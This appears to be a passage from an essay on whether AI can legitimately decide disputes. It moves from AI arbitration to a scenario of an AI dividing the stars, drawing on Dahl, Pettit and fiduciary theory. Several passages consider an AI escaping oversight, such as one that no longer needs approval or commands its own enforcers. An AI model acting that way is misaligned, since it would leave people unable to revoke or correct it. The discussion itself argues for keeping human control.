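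The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cost savings of 35–45% and cases that finish 20–25% faster. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, so they must have come from tests. The AAA has also claimed that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which is a much bigger time saving than 20–25%.

### An arbitrator accused of using ChatGPT

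John LaPaglia says an AI decided his case without his consent. He had lost an antitrust arbitration against Valve, which runs the video-game shop Steam, and in April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reported that he accused the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, of relying improperly on AI and of telling the parties that he wanted to decide quickly because he had a trip to the Galápagos Islands. LaPaglia's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* also complains that Saydah combined his claims with those of 22 other people.

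Valve replied that he had no concrete evidence. According to Esports Legal News (2025), his argument relied heavily on asking ChatGPT whether the award looked AI-written. Valve had a good point, since a chatbot's answer about who wrote a text is poor evidence.

The court dismissed *LaPaglia v. Valve* in December 2025 because it had no jurisdiction. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount in dispute was below the required $75,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The judge did not rule on the allegations about AI, according to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026), so the case sets no precedent for or against AI arbitration.

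Even a court with jurisdiction might not have helped him much. Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that federal law lets courts cancel an award for reasons such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but courts generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubts one invented citation would be enough to cancel an award. People who agree to arbitration give up most of their right to appeal, whether or not AI is involved.

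### Could the parties leave out the human?

The US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, so if two companies agree to accept a machine's decision, a court might have to hold them to it. But Amy Schmitz, another law professor, questions whether a court would enforce an award that no human had approved. *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of AAA-ICDR slides for UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, lists AI as a formal participant in a tribunal among the emerging questions.

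California's bill SB 574 would limit what the parties can choose by forbidding arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the summary on CalMatters. The Assembly passed the bill by 75 votes to 0 on 31 August 2026, and it went to the governor, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded that an earlier version would have kept the AAA's tool out of California-based arbitrations. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI could conflict with federal arbitration law.

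Many people who "agree" to arbitration have hardly any choice. That is one reason for California to protect even the roofer and the building firm from a procedure they both want, though they might reasonably question the need for that protection.

### Rights that people shouldn't be able to sell

In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale imagines a state that offers a disability claimant an extra $20 a month if she lets it search her social media for signs that she could work. A machine-learning program then decides whether her benefits stop, and she can't appeal. Pasquale argues that courts should reject such deals. He thinks that in all but the most trivial or routine disputes with the government, everyone should keep the right to explain their case, have a human decide it, get an explanation and appeal.

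American law already gives the claimant some protection. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot grant people an entitlement and, in the same law, deny them a fair procedure when it takes the entitlement away. Pasquale worries that a separate deal might get around this protection. Several US states already allow unions to waive public employees' due-process rights.

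The case for letting people choose is strongest when the full procedure costs more than the claim is worth. Suppose the roofer has a 70% chance of winning her $12,000, so her claim is worth $8,400 on average. If ordinary arbitration would cost her $9,000 that she couldn't recover, she would be better off dropping the claim. If AI cut the cost by 40%, to $5,400, she would gain $3,000 on average by bringing the claim. If she couldn't waive her right to the $9,000 procedure, she would get nothing. Bridget Mary McCormack, who runs the AAA and was once chief justice of Michigan, defends the tool on similar grounds in National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). Eric Posner suggested in his April lecture that AI might be adopted in private arbitration before it is in the courts, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

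I think the roofer should be free to accept the AI and the claimant shouldn't, because the roofer can still have an ordinary arbitrator if she refuses, while the claimant can't take her disability claim to another government. The poorer the claimant is, the harder it is to turn down $20. And if 95% of claimants took the deal, the state would probably keep very few human officials, so anyone who refused might wait a year for a decision and look as if she had something to hide.

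Private consent can be just as weak. Businesses have put arbitration clauses in consumer and employment contracts for decades, usually with a ban on class actions, as National Law Review's *Mass Arbitration Is Not Slowing Down* (2026) describes. The AAA expects its tool to handle consumer and employment disputes eventually, and people can agree to use it before any dispute exists. An employee's "opt-in" could then be one paragraph in a contract she signed on her first day.

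The European Court of Human Rights considered this kind of consent in 2018. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration by a sports tribunal to compete professionally, and the tribunal upheld her suspension for doping. The Court held that she hadn't freely given up her Article 6 rights, and that the tribunal should have granted her the public hearing she requested. A worker who had to accept an AI arbitrator to get a job could make the same argument.

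### By delegation

People will accept decisions from experts they didn't elect and can't easily check, as they do with central banks. The British Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998. The government sets the inflation target, now 2%. The Bank publishes its minutes and forecasts, and its governor has to write an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders for a limited time, and Parliament could end the Bank's independence with an ordinary law.

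The Bank has a limited mandate, others monitor it, and Parliament can revoke its powers. An AI that set interest rates on the same terms wouldn't be obviously illegitimate. Rost objects that the relationship could reverse if the AI understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood the AI. But members of parliament can monitor the AI by its results, such as inflation of 9%, without understanding its model, as long as the results come soon enough.

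Revoking a body's powers can be very difficult even without AI. The European Central Bank's independence rests on EU treaties, which member states can amend only unanimously. This is easier to accept because the bank can undo most of its own decisions. If it raises interest rates too far in March, it can lower them in April. Being able to reverse a decision may therefore matter more than being able to abolish the decision-maker.

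### Guardians, kind masters and trustees

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against "guardianship", or rule by people with superior knowledge and virtue, an idea that goes back to Plato. His objections are relevant to whether these precautions would still be needed if an AI governed better than any parliament. He thought governing takes moral judgment, for example about how much risk to accept, as well as technical knowledge, and that nobody knows how to identify good guardians or keep them good once they have power. Guardians would also have the final say, and people couldn't replace them as they can replace a doctor.

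In an earlier book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl worried that Americans had already let a small group of experts become guardians over nuclear strategy. Their knowledge of missiles didn't qualify them to decide how many lives a country should risk.

Rost points out that a superintelligent AI might appear to have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardian could have. That would answer only part of Dahl's argument, because people would still have to know that the AI's values were good and would stay good once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

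The philosopher Philip Pettit objects even to a guardian who is certain to be kind. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose master never interferes still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination, and he thinks a state avoids it only if its citizens share control over the state equally. By that standard, an AI could give everyone a generous share of the stars and still dominate them if they didn't have equal control over it.

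Another philosopher, Thomas Simpson, replies that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, since enough citizens acting together could always overpower any one of them. The objection has some force, but a majority has to organize itself and its members can change their minds, whereas an AI that commanded its own enforcers would need nobody's cooperation. If the AI made its ruling and then shut down, it could no longer dominate anyone, although the states it had favoured might dominate others.

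Fiduciary theory is easier to reconcile with an AI ruler. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interests, such as a trustee or a parent. The legal philosopher Evan Fox-Decent argues that a state's authority comes from a duty of this kind towards its people. The people need not have consented to that authority, just as children don't choose their parents. Rost considers this the theory most favourable to an AI with a limited role in government, because it doesn't depend on consent or superior knowledge.

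Trusts offer a way to include people who don't exist yet. Trustees often look after property for grandchildren who haven't been born, and an English court can approve changes to a trust on their behalf if the changes benefit them. But trustees have to keep accounts, and a court can remove them. Fiduciary theory likewise requires that people be able to revoke an AI's role, but if the AI is much more capable than they are, they could be unable to tell when they should. The law also discourages trusts that never end. In England, someone who sets up a private trust can generally leave open who finally gets the property for at most 125 years.

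### Nobody can sign for everyone

None of these ways of authorizing a decision works well for dividing the stars. No world parliament exists to pass a statute. States could delegate their own power to decide, but they don't own the stars, and a treaty doesn't normally bind a state that refuses to sign it. Such a state would keep its legal right to object while other countries' settlers moved in.

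Unanimous consent is almost impossible to get at this scale. Even if each of the 193 UN member states independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. If the decision needed the consent of everyone on Earth and only one person in a million refused, there would be about 8,000 refusals.

Democracies do not need unanimity because the losers can try again at the next election. A majority that imposed a permanent division would remove that chance, so it would be asking much more of the minority than a parliament normally does.

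People who haven't been born can't consent to an AI's ruling. With a steady population of 8 billion and lifespans of 80 years, about 100 million people are born each year, or a trillion in 10,000 years. Everyone alive today would make up less than 1% of the people bound by a ruling that lasted that long. Existing laws also bind people who weren't born when a parliament passed them, but those people can change the laws when they grow up, and this power to revoke takes the place of consent.

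Even if the states kept the power to revoke the AI's mandate, they could use it to control the result only between the ruling and the first launch. If the spacecraft left the day after the ruling, shutting the AI down a week later would not get back any stars.

### A ruling that people must ratify

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who had made a law would be dead after 19 years, and argued that the law should expire then. Madison replied that regular expiry would make property insecure and encourage factions to fight over every renewal. He added that later generations inherit improvements that earlier ones paid for, and that people who leave a law in place can be said to accept it.

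Madison's objections apply to a provisional division of the stars. Settlers have less reason to build on a planet they may lose, and whichever state becomes strongest will want to renegotiate. The treaty made the division permanent to prevent that.

The speed of light makes a compromise possible. No spacecraft can get more than 100 light years away within a century, and there are very roughly 15,000 stars inside that distance, or nearly 80 for each member of the United Nations. The AI could divide only those, and settlers could keep what they had settled. Everything farther away would stay unclaimed until people had seen how the first division worked and ratified a rule for the next one. People born in the meantime would get a vote. The states would still need strong enforcement to stop spacecraft from flying past the boundary.

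Much depends on what happens if a vote fails. If the old rule extended automatically to new stars, ratification would be a formality. If anyone could take what they liked, the strongest state would have a reason to sabotage the vote. Keeping the distant stars closed until a proposal passed would be safer. People could then refuse a bad proposal without losing much, as the roofer can refuse the AI and still have an arbitrator, so their approval would mean more.

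The voting rule would reopen the dispute over whether to count by country or by person. The EU partly solves this for many of its laws by requiring the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Under a similar rule for the stars, a proposal to give each country an equal share would probably fail because the countries supporting it had too few people, while one to give each person an equal share would probably win too few countries. An AI whose proposal had to pass such a vote might suggest dividing half of the stars by country and half by person.
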